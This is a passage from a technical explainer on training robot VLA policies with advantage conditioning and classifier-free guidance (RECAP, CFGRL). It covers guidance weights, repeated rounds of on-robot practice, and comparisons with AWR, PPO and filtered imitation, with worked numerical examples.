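Both averages are taken over the clean actions that the noisy chunk $a_u$ could still become under the reference policy. The expressions are equal when *w* = 1 or when the chunk has no noise left, so it can become only one action.

In the shirt example, a hem grip gets a positive label 90 per cent of the time, a collar grip 50 per cent and a sleeve grip 20 per cent. If a noisy chunk is equally likely to become a hem grip or a sleeve grip, its correct weight at *w* = 2 is the average of the squared probabilities, (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.43. Guidance squares the average probability instead, which gives 0.55² = 0.30. A chunk that is certain to become a collar grip has a weight of 0.25 either way. Guidance therefore gives the first chunk too little weight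 relative to the second.

The same difference may explain why higher weights helped with CFGRL's two-valued label, even though in theory they should change nothing. Suppose one noisy chunk has a 50 per cent chance of ending up positive and another has 90 per cent. Their correct weights are 0.5 and 0.9, whatever *w* is, but guidance at *w* = 3 changes them to 0.13 and 0.73. Guidance therefore pushes samples strongly away from the doubtful chunk, and they tend to finish well away from the boundary between positive and negative actions. This explanation doesn't depend on errors in the network, so if it is the main cause, the effect would remain even with many labelled actions for every situation.

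*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that a higher guidance weight makes the sampler draw more heavily from the edge of the conditioned distribution's range, both for mixtures of distributions with a limited range and for mixtures of Gaussians. It also proves that if the network's predictions contain any error, a large enough weight takes the samples outside that range.

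Suppose recorded folds move the cloth at 10 to 50 centimetres per second, and every fold above 40 gets a positive label. The intended policy would choose speeds between 40 and 50 with the same relative frequencies as in the recordings. Guidance pushes the policy away from the slower, unlabelled folds, so at a high weight most folds would be close to 50. At an even higher weight, an imperfect network would produce some folds faster than any in the recordings, and the value function has never evaluated folds that fast.

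### What happened in CFGRL's experiments

Frans and colleagues tested guidance with two kinds of condition on simulated tasks. For offline RL, they conditioned on the advantage label and tried weights of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 on each task.

The other experiments used goals and needed no value function. The network learns to imitate the actions an agent took before reaching a given goal. A weight of 0 gives imitation without a goal, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary goal-conditioned imitation. The researchers fixed *w* at 3 for all 24 tasks. Compared with *w* = 1, the success rate rose on 17 tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on three. The table gives some of the largest gains and all three losses.

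| Task | Success at *w* = 1 | Success at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant (steering a point through a very large maze) | 4% | 30% |
| visual-cube-single (moving one cube, using camera images) | 13% | 37% |
| visual-scene (handling several objects, using camera images) | 25% | 40% |
| pointmaze-teleport | 46% | 41% |
| visual-cube-double | 10% | 7% |
| cube-double | 3% | 2% |

Based on the spread between training runs, the gain in the first row is about seven standard errors and the gain in the second about four. None of the three losses reaches two standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The loss in the teleport maze may be real, because its portals have random exits and conditioning on success also rewards lucky exits, an effect that a higher weight would reinforce. However, a simulated four-legged robot in a maze of the same type improved from 24 to 35 per cent.

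Frans and colleagues also trained two-level policies, in which one network proposes intermediate goals and another acts on them, and applied guidance to both networks. This often helped a great deal. For example, a simulated humanoid's success rate in a medium-sized maze rose from 23 to 64 per cent. But on pointmaze-large the rate fell from 75 to 57 per cent, a drop of about five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The single-level policy's rate on the same maze rose from 74 to 77 per cent. The two-level policy may have done worse because guidance produced an extreme intermediate goal and then an extreme action, but no experiment applied guidance to each level separately.

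In a full sweep of weights on the 17 tasks without camera images, success rates again mostly rose with *w* but sometimes declined beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because the policy moves too far from the data.

CFGRL's single shared network extrapolated better than two separate ones, and simple arithmetic suggests why sharing matters more at high weights. If both predictions have the same error *e*, the guided velocity has an error of (1 − *w*)*e* + *we* = *e* at any weight. If the errors are independent and equally large, the combined error has a typical size of

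$$e\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}$$

which is 2.2*e* at *w* = 2 and 3.6*e* at *w* = 3. Two predictions from one network are likely to share many of their errors.

Raising the guidance weight *w* is a poor remedy when the network has barely learned to use the label, even if the same network predicts both velocities. If the network ignores the label, the two velocities are the same and *w* has no effect. If it responds only weakly, the difference between them may be mostly error, and a higher *w* will amplify that error along with the useful signal.

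### Why RECAP uses lower weights

Amin and colleagues run their policies at *w* = 1 by default and use moderate weights, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where they help. They found that high weights can push actions to the edge of the range the policy learned and lead to overly aggressive motions. This agrees with Chidambaram and colleagues' result, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the aggressive motions on RECAP's robots.

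Instead, they mostly rely on a stricter threshold. At *w* = 1 the sampler's target is the conditioned policy, so the overshoot described above does not arise. For *w* ≥ 1, the intended policy's divergence cannot exceed −*w* ln *p* nats. Labelling 40 per cent of the actions positive and setting *w* to 2.5 gives a limit of 2.29 nats. Labelling 10 per cent positive and keeping *w* at 1 gives almost the same limit, 2.30 nats. At *w* = 2.5, however, the sampled policy can exceed the limit because guidance overshoots.

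The better results at *w* = 3 in CFGRL do not necessarily contradict RECAP's advice. CFGRL fixed the threshold at zero, which leaves more room for sharpening afterwards than a threshold that only 10 or 40 per cent of actions pass, and its goal-conditioned tests used no threshold. Its tests were also simulated, so an arm could move at its limits without wearing out its motors or damaging the objects it handled.

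The choice of weight also depends on how long testing takes. In simulation, trying another weight takes almost no time. On a real robot, testing five weights with 50 attempts each, at up to 200 seconds per attempt, could take about 14 hours. Even then, 50 attempts per weight would not reliably distinguish a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 90, because the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. A quicker first step is to sample chunks at several weights for recorded observations and measure how many have speeds outside the recorded range. This finds weights that are clearly too high, but it cannot identify the best one.

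### Ways to make guidance safer

One simple change is to leave guidance out of the last few denoising steps. Mishra and Manchester (2026) do this in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* for a policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. To make the pusher move clockwise around the head of the block, they guided a trained policy with slopes calculated directly from clockwise demonstrations. The guided policy moved clockwise and scored 0.88, while the unguided policy scored 0.90 but did not meet the clockwise condition. A policy built from the clockwise demonstrations alone also met the condition but scored 0.79.

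They omit guidance in the late denoising steps because the guidance term can become very large there. The slope of the log-probability is roughly the distance to the nearest suitable action divided by the variance of the noise. If that action is 0.5 away, the slope is 0.5/0.1² = 50 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5/0.01² = 5,000 when the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01. This matters if the trained policy has no suitable action nearby. If it has one, the early steps only need to bring the chunk close enough for ordinary denoising to reach it. The score of 0.88 doesn't show how much the omission contributed. RECAP is less prone to the problem because both of its predictions come from one network trained on the same recordings.

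Omitting guidance from the late steps also does little to reduce the overshoot. In the sleeve example, changing *w* from 3 to 1 for the last fifth of the sampling path leaves the average pull at 2.00 and raises the variance only from 0.13 to 0.14. Doing so for the last two-fifths lowers the average to 1.95, still far from the intended 1.5. Most of the movement happens in the early steps, so using a lower weight throughout is a more direct solution.

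Hu and colleagues address the overshoot itself by training a separate network to estimate the missing term. They treat the action value as locally linear and the possible clean actions as Gaussian so that the average can be calculated. Their method outperformed many others on more than 30 simulated tasks, but it is still an approximation and requires a function that assigns a value to each action. RECAP's value function doesn't take the action as input, so RECAP would need another network to use this method.

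Another option is to change what guidance pushes away from. Park and colleagues run a VLA a second time with part of its attention mechanism disabled, so that the commands within a chunk are no longer coordinated, and push the original chunk away from this version. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks, this raised the success rate from 38.8 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for ordinary classifier-free guidance on the instruction. With their method too, setting the weight too high reduced the success rate.

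Their measurements also give limited evidence on whether guidance makes robots move roughly. On the real arm, the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was almost the same with guidance on the instruction (1,317 radians per second cubed) as without guidance (1,353). But a fast, forceful motion can have little jerk, so this does not rule out the aggressive behaviour that Amin and colleagues describe. The test also applied guidance to the instruction instead of the advantage label. A VLA without its instruction has to infer the task from the scene, so its prediction may mix several tasks. Removing the advantage label leaves the task specified and takes away only the information about how well to do it.

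## Repeating the cycle on real robots

RECAP improves a policy in rounds. The robot attempts a task many times, people mark which attempts succeeded, and Amin and colleagues retrain both networks on the enlarged set of recordings. Each round can therefore correct mistakes that appeared only when the previous policy ran on a robot.

### The full loop

The process starts with pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several kinds of robot. Amin and colleagues first train the value function on these demonstrations, then train the policy with labels from the value function. The demonstrations include some failures, such as a robot tipping over a water filter while trying to take it out of a fridge, so the value function is trained on examples of failure before any robot has practised.

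After that, the researchers work on each task separately:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained policy on demonstrations of the task, with every label set to positive. This happens only once.
2. Run the policy on the robot with the label set to positive. In some attempts the robot works alone, and in others an operator watches and can take over.
3. Record whether each attempt succeeded, and add it to the task's dataset.
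4. Fine-tune the pre-trained value function on the whole dataset.
5. Label the dataset with the new value function, and fine-tune the pre-trained policy on it.
6. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

One round is often enough for a significant improvement. A round took 20 to 520 hours of computing on an H100 chip, depending on the task and the size of its dataset. The value function is needed only for training, so the finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary VLA.

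Each task ends up with its own specialist policy. The 2025 paper also mentions a generalist that Amin and colleagues trained from scratch, but gives no results for it, and the conference version doesn't mention it.

### Why each round restarts

Steps 4 and 5 start from the pre-trained checkpoint, the saved weights from the end of pre-training, instead of continuing from the previous round's networks. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. They don't define drift or compare the two approaches, and in the 2025 paper they say that continuing from the latest model might also work well.

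One likely form of drift is that old mistakes stay in the weights. Suppose the first value function wrongly labels a hard tug on the sleeve as positive, and the policy learns to tug. In the second round, a better value function labels the tug as negative. The policy would then have to unlearn the habit if training continued from the previous weights, but not if it restarted.

Another likely form is forgetting. A network that trains for a long time on one task can lose skills it learned from others, such as how to regrasp a slippery fabric. If each round takes 10,000 training steps, a policy that continues through three rounds ends up 30,000 steps from pre-training, while one that restarts each round is never more than 10,000 steps away. Continuing would also be a problem for the value function, which would train on the first round's attempts again in every later round and be more likely to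 memorise how each one ended.

Restarting resets the weights, but the demonstrations and all earlier attempts stay in the dataset. The reference policy is therefore a mixture of the operators and every policy so far. The improvement theorem guarantees only that the new policy will beat this mixture, so a round can still make the robot worse. Suppose the demonstrations average 120 seconds, the first policy's attempts 110 and the second policy's 80, and each group makes up a third of the data. The mixture then averages about 103 seconds. A third policy that takes 95 seconds beats the mixture but is slower than the second policy.

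### What corrections teach and what practice teaches

Corrections show the policy how to recover from its mistakes and can introduce actions it would never try. In the box task, flattened cardboard sheets sometimes stick together, so the robot picks up several and has to put the extras back. If the policy never puts a sheet back, its own attempts contain no example to label positive, but an operator can supply one. Amin and colleagues rely on corrections for this kind of exploration and for large mistakes, but they note that taking over mid-motion is disruptive.

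Practice teaches finer details, such as which of two good grips saves half a second. It also provides negative examples, which the policy needs to learn what to avoid. RECAP labels every correction positive, so after the demonstrations, negative labels come only from the robot's own behaviour. In the company's account for general readers, Amin and colleagues write that demonstrations define a behaviour, coaching refines the strategy, and practice perfects the execution.

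Mixing data from autonomous attempts and operator takeovers can distort the value function. Suppose a robot working alone on a badly tangled shirt fails 80 per cent of the time and otherwise needs another 80 seconds. If failure has a value of −1 and success has a value of minus the remaining time divided by a 200-second limit, the tangle has a value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.88. If an operator takes over, the shirt is finished in 40 seconds, for a value of −0.2. If operators step in half the time, the value function will learn the average, −0.54.

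Now suppose the robot loosens the tangle by itself and reaches a situation worth −0.70, where operators no longer step in. The true value has risen from −0.88 to −0.70, but the estimated value has fallen from −0.54 to −0.70, so a good recovery gets a negative label. This is an inference from how RECAP calculates returns, and it assumes that a rescued attempt counts as a success. No published experiment has measured the effect.

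In the conference version, Amin and colleagues tested what practice adds by training a policy on demonstrations and corrections only. It did worse on T-shirts and shorts than the full method. They also report that whether corrections or practice helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

However, the same paper describes the T-shirt data as collected without human corrections. If that is also true of this test, the weaker policy learned only from demonstrations, and the result shows that practice helps but not that it adds anything to corrections. The researchers may have collected separate corrections for the test, but the main text does not describe any.

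### Tasks and recordings

The same type of two-armed robot performed all the tasks. The table lists the time limits, the success criteria, and the number of attempts that Amin and colleagues collected for training.

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item taken from a basket, folded and stacked | 200 s | 300 per round | None |
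| Diverse laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | All steps completed without a critical mistake | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | A flat sheet folded, labelled and placed in a crate | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round |
| Collar test | One T-shirt folded with its collar centred and facing up | 200 s | 600 per round | None, according to the main text |

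The diverse-laundry policy trained on 11 types of item, including towels, jeans, socks and underwear. Its score comes from folding button-up shirts, one of the hardest types, so it probably understates how well the policy folds a typical load. In the espresso task, the robot picks up the portafilter, grinds the coffee, tamps it, locks the portafilter into the machine, fetches the cup, extracts the shot and serves the drink. This task had one round of practice, while the T-shirt and box tasks had two each.

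The papers describe the set-up inconsistently. They give task lengths of 5 to 15 minutes, but two of the main tasks have a 200-second limit and none has a limit above 10 minutes. The appendix of the 2025 paper calls the 600 box recordings "demonstrations", while the main text of both versions calls them autonomous trials. The main text is more likely to be right, because it describes them the same way twice. If the appendix were right, the box policy would have learned mostly from people.

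The amount of new data is small compared with the pre-training data. Even if all 960 attempts in a round of box assembly had run to the 600-second limit, they would total 160 hours (about 53 on each of the three robots). That total is less than 1 per cent of 20,000 hours of demonstrations.

### Results over one and two rounds

Amin and colleagues report each policy's success rate and its throughput, the number of successes per hour. If a share *p* of attempts succeed and the average attempt lasts *T* seconds, counting failures, then

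$$\text{throughput} = \frac{3600\,p}{T}$$

ignoring any time between attempts. A policy can therefore raise its throughput by succeeding more often, by working faster, or both.

For T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Throughput rose by 50 per cent over the two rounds, more than a higher success rate alone could have produced. For example, if the success rate rose from 85 to 95 per cent and attempts took the same time, throughput would rise by only 12 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would also require cutting the average attempt from 60 seconds to about 45. Both versions of the paper describe this task as improving without corrections, which makes it the clearest evidence that practice can speed up a policy.

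The 300 attempts in each round served as both an evaluation of the current policy and training data for the next one. At a success rate of 90 per cent, 300 attempts give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but not to distinguish 92 per cent from 94.

Box assembly improved less smoothly. The success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first round before rising sharply after the second. The average attempt must therefore have taken longer after the first round. For example, if the success rate rose from 60 to 70 per cent while the average attempt went from 400 to 500 seconds, throughput would fall from 5.4 to 5.0 boxes an hour.

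Corrections may partly explain the fall. More than a third of the attempts in each round included them, and an operator straightening a badly folded flap may work slowly and carefully. Since RECAP labels the whole correction positive, the policy could learn to be more careful as well as more successful. The fall could also be partly due to chance. Amin and colleagues suggest only that a long task needs more data before performance improves significantly.

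The size of the second round's gain depends on the baseline. The 2025 paper reports that throughput improved twofold after the second round, while the conference version reports a twofold improvement during that round. If throughput fell from 10 to 8 boxes an hour in the first round and then doubled to 16 in the second, the final policy would be only 1.6 times as productive as the original.

The final box policy succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at both folding and labelling within the time limit, and most failures came from running out of time. It also made some mistakes when placing the finished box on the stack, so its success rate for the whole task may be slightly below 90 per cent. Amin and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate of at least 90 per cent for every task except diverse laundry.

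The largest gains were on diverse laundry and espresso, where on-robot data more than doubled throughput compared with the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations and reduced failures by about half. In the company's account for general readers, Amin and colleagues report a much bigger change for espresso, with the success rate also more than doubling.

These two descriptions of the espresso result are hard to reconcile. If failures fell by half and the final success rate was 90 per cent, the starting rate was 80 per cent. For throughput to double, the average attempt would then have had to become 44 per cent shorter, even though the robot still has to wait for the grinder and the espresso machine. If instead the success rate more than doubled to just over 90 per cent, it started below about 45 per cent, and failures fell by a factor of more than five. The researchers' phrase "more than 2×" for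 the reduction in failures is consistent with both cases, but "about a factor of two" is consistent only with the first.

Physical Intelligence also ran the policies for hours at a time. One made espresso for 13 hours straight according to the papers, or 18 hours (5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.) according to the company's post. Another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home over more than two hours. A third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate maker. These runs are good evidence that small errors did not build up until the robot needed human help, but weaker evidence about success rates, because a robot can fold one shirt badly and go on to the next.

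### The collar experiment

The collar experiment tests whether RECAP can remove one fault, folding a T-shirt so that its collar faces down. Amin and colleagues placed a single orange T-shirt flat on the table in the position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time and worked quickly.

The design suits the method. The policy failed often but not always, so its attempts included correct folds that the value function could label positive. At a 30 per cent success rate, for example, the first 600 attempts would have included 180 correct folds. Every attempt also started from the same position, which let the value function compare hundreds of continuations of almost the same situation. Ordinary laundry provides far fewer such comparisons because each crumpled shirt looks different.

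The main text does not give the number of test folds, so it is unclear how precise the 97 per cent is. A result of 29 successes in 30 folds would round to that figure, and the true success rate could then plausibly be as low as 83 per cent. With 97 successes in 100 folds, it could plausibly be as low as 91 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the policy learned from practice alone. Amin and colleagues state in the main text of the 2025 paper that the experiment used no interventions or additional demonstrations, and they again describe the data as entirely autonomous in the conference version. But the 2025 appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 attempts with corrections (280 + 378) for the same experiment. The researchers may have collected the corrections without using them to train the reported policy. If they did use them, about two-fifths of the new recordings included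 human help, and the experiment would show that the full method can remove a fault, but not that practice alone can.

At best, the result covers one shirt in one starting position. The researchers do not report whether the policy learned to keep the collar up on other shirts, or whether focusing on this fault made it worse at anything else.

### Missing comparisons and human work

The final policies clearly beat the ones trained on demonstrations, but it is hard to tell which part of RECAP caused the improvement. Their training added new recordings, new labels from a retrained value function and, on most tasks, corrections. The most useful missing comparison is a policy trained on all of the same recordings without advantage labels. Another is a policy trained only on the successful attempts. Amin and colleagues collected the new recordings in the same setting where they tested the policies,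 so without these comparisons, we can't rule out that some of the improvement came simply from having more data from that setting.

The results across tasks do not settle the question either. Throughput more than doubled on two tasks, both of which used corrections, and rose 50 per cent on T-shirts and shorts, which used none. That could mean corrections are very valuable, but the T-shirt policy also had less room to improve because it was already close to its maximum success rate. The comparison with two other training methods, AWR and PPO, comes closer to isolating the label's effect, because all three methods learned from the same on-robot recordings.

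RECAP also needs a lot of human work. Someone has to judge every attempt, step in to make corrections, and reset the scene by crumpling the shirt again or putting out a new sheet of cardboard. A round of box assembly requires 960 judgements and about as many resets. Amin and colleagues suggest that high-level policies that reason through resetting a scene could automate some of this work.

The robot does little deliberate exploration, so new behaviour comes from randomness in the policy's sampling and from operators. If the policy uses a better folding technique in 1 per cent of its attempts, about three of 300 attempts will include it, and the value function will have examples to identify. At a rate of one in 10,000, the technique has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in those 300 attempts.

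The policy is updated only in batches, so the robot can make the same mistake hundreds of times before the next round of training addresses it. The researchers chose batch updates for convenience and consider continuous updating a promising next step.

Physical Intelligence produced all of these results by testing its own robots. The company has released the weights and code of an earlier model, π0, but outside groups have had to study RECAP through reproductions, such as the one in *RePO-VLA*. Reproductions can test the method but cannot check the reported figures, which also depend on the company's pre-training data.

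### Physical Intelligence's later models

For its next major model, Physical Intelligence kept RECAP's data but changed how the policy uses it. The company's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a single generalist trained partly on recordings generated while training policies with RECAP. In the company's tests, this model matched the success rates of the separate specialists for laundry, espresso and boxes, with similar or higher throughput. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that it has a 4-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert. These sizes are the same as in π∗0.6, so a larger network does not explain the result.

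The new model's prompt can include language instructions, images of the next goal, the type of robot control, and metadata about the speed and quality of an episode. Physical Intelligence's list of these inputs does not include an advantage label. As in RECAP, slow or failed attempts can still be used for training, but their descriptions now cover how the task was performed. When the robot runs, it is prompted for high speed and high quality.

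Speed and quality metadata were not new, since the model behind π∗0.6 already accepted text about how to perform a task. RECAP added the advantage label, but the generalist apparently relies on the metadata without the label.

This seems like a step back towards conditioning on the result of a whole episode, which favours easy starts and overlooks clumsy moments. These problems are probably less serious here because RECAP had already improved the specialists that produced much of the data. If a specialist rarely crumples a folded shirt, a model that imitates its fast, high-quality episodes will rarely see that mistake. So the value function still shapes the generalist's behaviour through this data, although the generalist never receives the value function's labels.

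The comparison does not show that metadata works better than advantage labels, because the generalist learned from the specialists' recordings and also from human videos and data from many other tasks and robots. A fair test would be to train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with each kind of label.

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method for online RL, which improves the policy during data collection. The method extracts an "RL token" from a VLA and improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. This addresses RECAP's reliance on large batches, at least for short, precise movements.

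Outside companies can now run a simpler loop themselves. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a service for fine-tuning the company's latest models. Customers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on their robot, and study the failures to decide what to demonstrate next, whereas RECAP trains on the failures directly. One customer, the robot maker Almond, spent four days on this loop to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

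## Choosing between advantage conditioning and other methods

Advantage conditioning is a method of policy extraction, the step that turns a value function into a policy. Other methods can start from the same recordings and value function, but they differ in how they use bad recordings, whether they need the probability of an action, what keeps the policy near the reference policy, and whether an engineer can change how far the policy is from the reference after training. Advantage conditioning trains on bad recordings with a negative label and needs no action probabilities. The threshold limits how far the policy moves from the reference during training, and an engineer can change that distance afterwards with the guidance weight.

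### Filtered imitation

Filtered imitation keeps the recordings that pass a test, such as a successful ending or an advantage above a threshold, discards the rest, and trains a policy by ordinary imitation on what remains. It needs no action likelihoods because it uses the same flow-matching loss as plain imitation. The policy stays near the reference policy because it copies only recorded actions. If a share *p* of the actions in a situation pass the filter, the KL divergence from the reference policy in that situation cannot exceed −ln *p* nats, the same bound as for a positive label. Changing how far the policy moves from the reference requires a new filter and retraining.

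In theory, filtered imitation and advantage conditioning at *w* = 1 produce the same policy if they use the same threshold. In the first section's example, an imitator trained only on the four positive grips would choose the hem 75 per cent of the time, as the conditioned policy does.

Any difference in robot performance between advantage conditioning and filtering must come from how the network learns. A conditioned network also trains on the recordings that filtering discards, and it can use classifier-free guidance. Filtering may leave only a tenth of the data, but the resulting network doesn't depend on a label, so it could easily perform better if the conditioned network barely responds to its label.

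### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Xue Bin Peng, Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps all of the recordings but multiplies each one's imitation loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{A(o,a)/\beta}\,\lVert v_\theta(a_u,u,o,\ell)-(a-z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Bad recordings get small weights and so have little influence. The method doesn't require likelihoods, because the weight multiplies the flow-matching loss directly. Its target is the exponential policy from the second section, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Changing β requires another training run, because it changes the weights in the loss.

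With β at 10 seconds, the sleeve, collar and hem grips (advantages of −10, +2 and +22) have weights of 0.37, 1.22 and 9.03. One hem recording counts as much as about 25 sleeve recordings, and 100 recordings are only as informative as about 33 equally weighted ones. Frans and colleagues observed this effect in training, where AWR's gradients were very uneven within a batch. Amin and colleagues object that AWR discards or heavily down-weights so much data that it amounts to a kind of filtered imitation.

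AWR keeps the size of each advantage, which a two-valued label loses. In an earlier example, the label favoured a hard tug over a steady lift, even though the lift was better on average. With β set to 20 seconds, a policy trained with AWR would choose the lift 62 per cent of the time.

AWR's exponential weighting also magnifies luck, though. A lucky fling of the shirt had an advantage of +74 seconds, while smoothing the shirt reliably had +34. With β at 10 seconds, the lucky fling gets a weight of about 1,600 and smoothing gets 30, so AWR would fling 85 per cent of the shirts, although flinging is much slower on average. Advantage conditioning with a threshold of zero smoothed 91 per cent. Both examples estimate advantages from single recordings, as RECAP does. An accurate Q-function would average out the luck and make AWR safer.

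### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantages and lower the probability of the rest, so bad recordings push the policy away from particular actions. The best-known method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It discourages changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This band, called the trust region, keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data, and its width is fixed during training.

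PPO needs action likelihoods, which a flow-matching model does not readily provide. Calculating one exactly means tracing an action chunk back to the noise it came from and adding up how much the flow expands or contracts along the way, in about 700 dimensions. Newer methods can avoid this difficulty. According to Kong and colleagues, πRL reformulates the denoising process so that exact likelihoods are available.

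PPO and its relatives also work best with fresh attempts from the current policy. In simulation, Kong and colleagues used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that replaces the value function with comparisons between attempts from the same starting point. They collected 512 attempts for each of 100 updates. At 100 seconds per attempt, those 51,200 attempts would take more than 1,400 hours on a real robot. Reducing the number to 256 per update lowered the baseline's success rate to 90.3 per cent, and at 128 its training became unstable. By comparison, RECAP's T-shirt task used 300 attempts in each round.

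### Small add-ons to a frozen model

Another option is to freeze the VLA and train a small network beside it. A residual policy adds a correction to each of the VLA's commands. Noise steering chooses the random noise from which the VLA generates a chunk. This works because a sampler that adds no further noise always turns the same starting noise into the same chunk. A third approach samples several chunks and uses a Q-function to select the best. All three can use reinforcement learning to learn from bad attempts, and none needs the VLA's action likelihoods. Capping the size of the correction keeps a residual policy near the reference, while noise steering stays near it as long as the chosen noise is typical of what the VLA saw in training. Engineers can often adjust the distance from the reference after training, for example by scaling down the correction.

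With selection, the number of candidates controls the distance. Choosing the best of *N* independent samples gives a KL divergence of at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats. For eight samples that is 1.20 nats, the same as the bound for a threshold that 30 per cent of actions pass. However, the robot has to generate eight chunks each time and may choose one because the Q-function overestimates its value.

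These methods suit a policy that is already nearly right. A residual correction can move a gripper a few millimetres, but it cannot easily turn one folding technique into another, and noise steering can produce only behaviour that the VLA can already generate. Amin and colleagues distinguish RECAP from these methods because it trains the entire VLA. They also note that some add-on methods later train the VLA to reproduce the improved behaviour, which partly removes the limitation.

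### RECAP against AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR and PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, using all the data from their final policy's training. RECAP achieved by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded more slowly. PPO was stable only with a small trust region of 0.01, and it performed poorly. Both AWR and PPO struggled to improve on RECAP's starting policy, which had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task.

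All three methods used the same data, but AWR and PPO started from the ordinary π0.6 model, whereas RECAP started from the version pre-trained with advantage labels. Elsewhere in the paper, this pre-training led to better results after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so it may account for part of the gap.

It is also unclear whether AWR was tuned as carefully as RECAP. For this task, the RECAP paper tightens RECAP's threshold to the top 10 per cent. The equivalent change for AWR is to lower β, but the paper reports neither its value nor a search over values. If β were too high, AWR would produce a policy that succeeds but works slowly, because its weights would all be close to 1 and it would copy the demonstrators' pace.

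If advantages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second, as in the earlier example, AWR's average lead is only half a second with β at 2 seconds. Lowering β to 0.57 seconds raises the lead to 1.75 seconds, matching the top 10 per cent of recordings, but makes the dataset only as informative as 5 per cent of its recordings would be with equal weights. The equivalent figure for a simple filter is 10 per cent. So AWR might have lost even with careful tuning, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

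For PPO, the small trust region may explain most of the result. Amin and colleagues follow a variant called SPO, which for each action maximises

$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2$$

where *r* is the ratio of new to reference probability and ε is the size of the trust region. (The formula in their appendix lacks the square. This is probably a misprint, since without it the objective would push every ratio down at ε = 0.01.) The maximum is at *r* = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one. With ε at 0.01, the ideal change to a hem grip that the reference policy uses 20 per cent of the time is an increase to 20.2 per cent. If the reference stays fixed and the ratios are accurate, the divergence is below 0.01 nats, whereas a 10 per cent threshold allows up to 2.30.

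The ratios are inaccurate because the researchers approximate each likelihood using the error of a single denoising step. They treat that error as Gaussian, so the logarithm of the ratio is half the fall in total squared error. For a chunk of 700 numbers with a squared error of 0.1 each, the total is 70, and a fall of just 0.02 raises the ratio by 1 per cent. Small errors in the network can therefore change the ratio a lot, which may be why a larger trust region was unstable.

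Amin and colleagues argue that using the final dataset slightly favours AWR and PPO, because it contains better attempts collected while running RECAP. That is plausible for AWR, but PPO is designed to learn from its own recent attempts, and here it had to learn from people and other policies. The result is good evidence against using PPO on a fixed set of robot recordings, but little evidence about how PPO would perform with a fast simulator.

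### CFGRL's simulated benchmark

Frans and colleagues were more open about how they tuned the alternatives. They tested five methods on nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. They also tested three of the methods on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic. Every method used the same Q-function, so differences in the results came from policy extraction.

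Two of the methods follow the Q-function's gradient towards actions with higher predicted returns. DDPG does this directly and adds an imitation term to keep the policy near the data. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a policy that generates an action in one step, and keeps its actions close to those of a separate flow-matching policy trained by imitation. Neither method requires computing action likelihoods, but both can learn to exploit errors in the Q-function, and changing the strength of the imitation term requires retraining.

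The table shows success rates on some of the tasks, including all four that CFGRL lost.

| Task | AWR | AWR with diffusion | FQL | DDPG | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square-ph (an arm fits a square nut onto a peg) | not tested | 15.6% | 4.4% | not tested | 50.0% |
| antsoccer-arena (a four-legged robot moves a ball) | 8.3% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 41.7% |
| pointmaze-large | 41.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
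| antmaze-teleport | 10.0% | 5.0% | 37.5% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| cube-single | 40.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 8.3% | 45.8% |
| puzzle-3x3 | 1.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

CFGRL had the best or joint-best score on 13 of the 17 tasks, including all eight from Robomimic. Its lead on square-ph is at least five standard errors, judging by the spread between training runs. On several other tasks, its lead is too small to mean much. For example, it succeeded on 6.7 per cent of attempts at transport-ph, against 5.6 per cent for AWR with diffusion.

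CFGRL's loss on pointmaze-large apparently came from one failed run. Its four runs had a mean of 75.0 and a standard deviation of 43.3, which matches three runs at 100 per cent and one at zero. A team that trains only one policy could not average out such a failure. The loss on antmaze-teleport is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The maze's random exits may not be the cause, since CFGRL was the best method on the version with a simple point instead of a four-legged robot. The other two losses could be due to chance.

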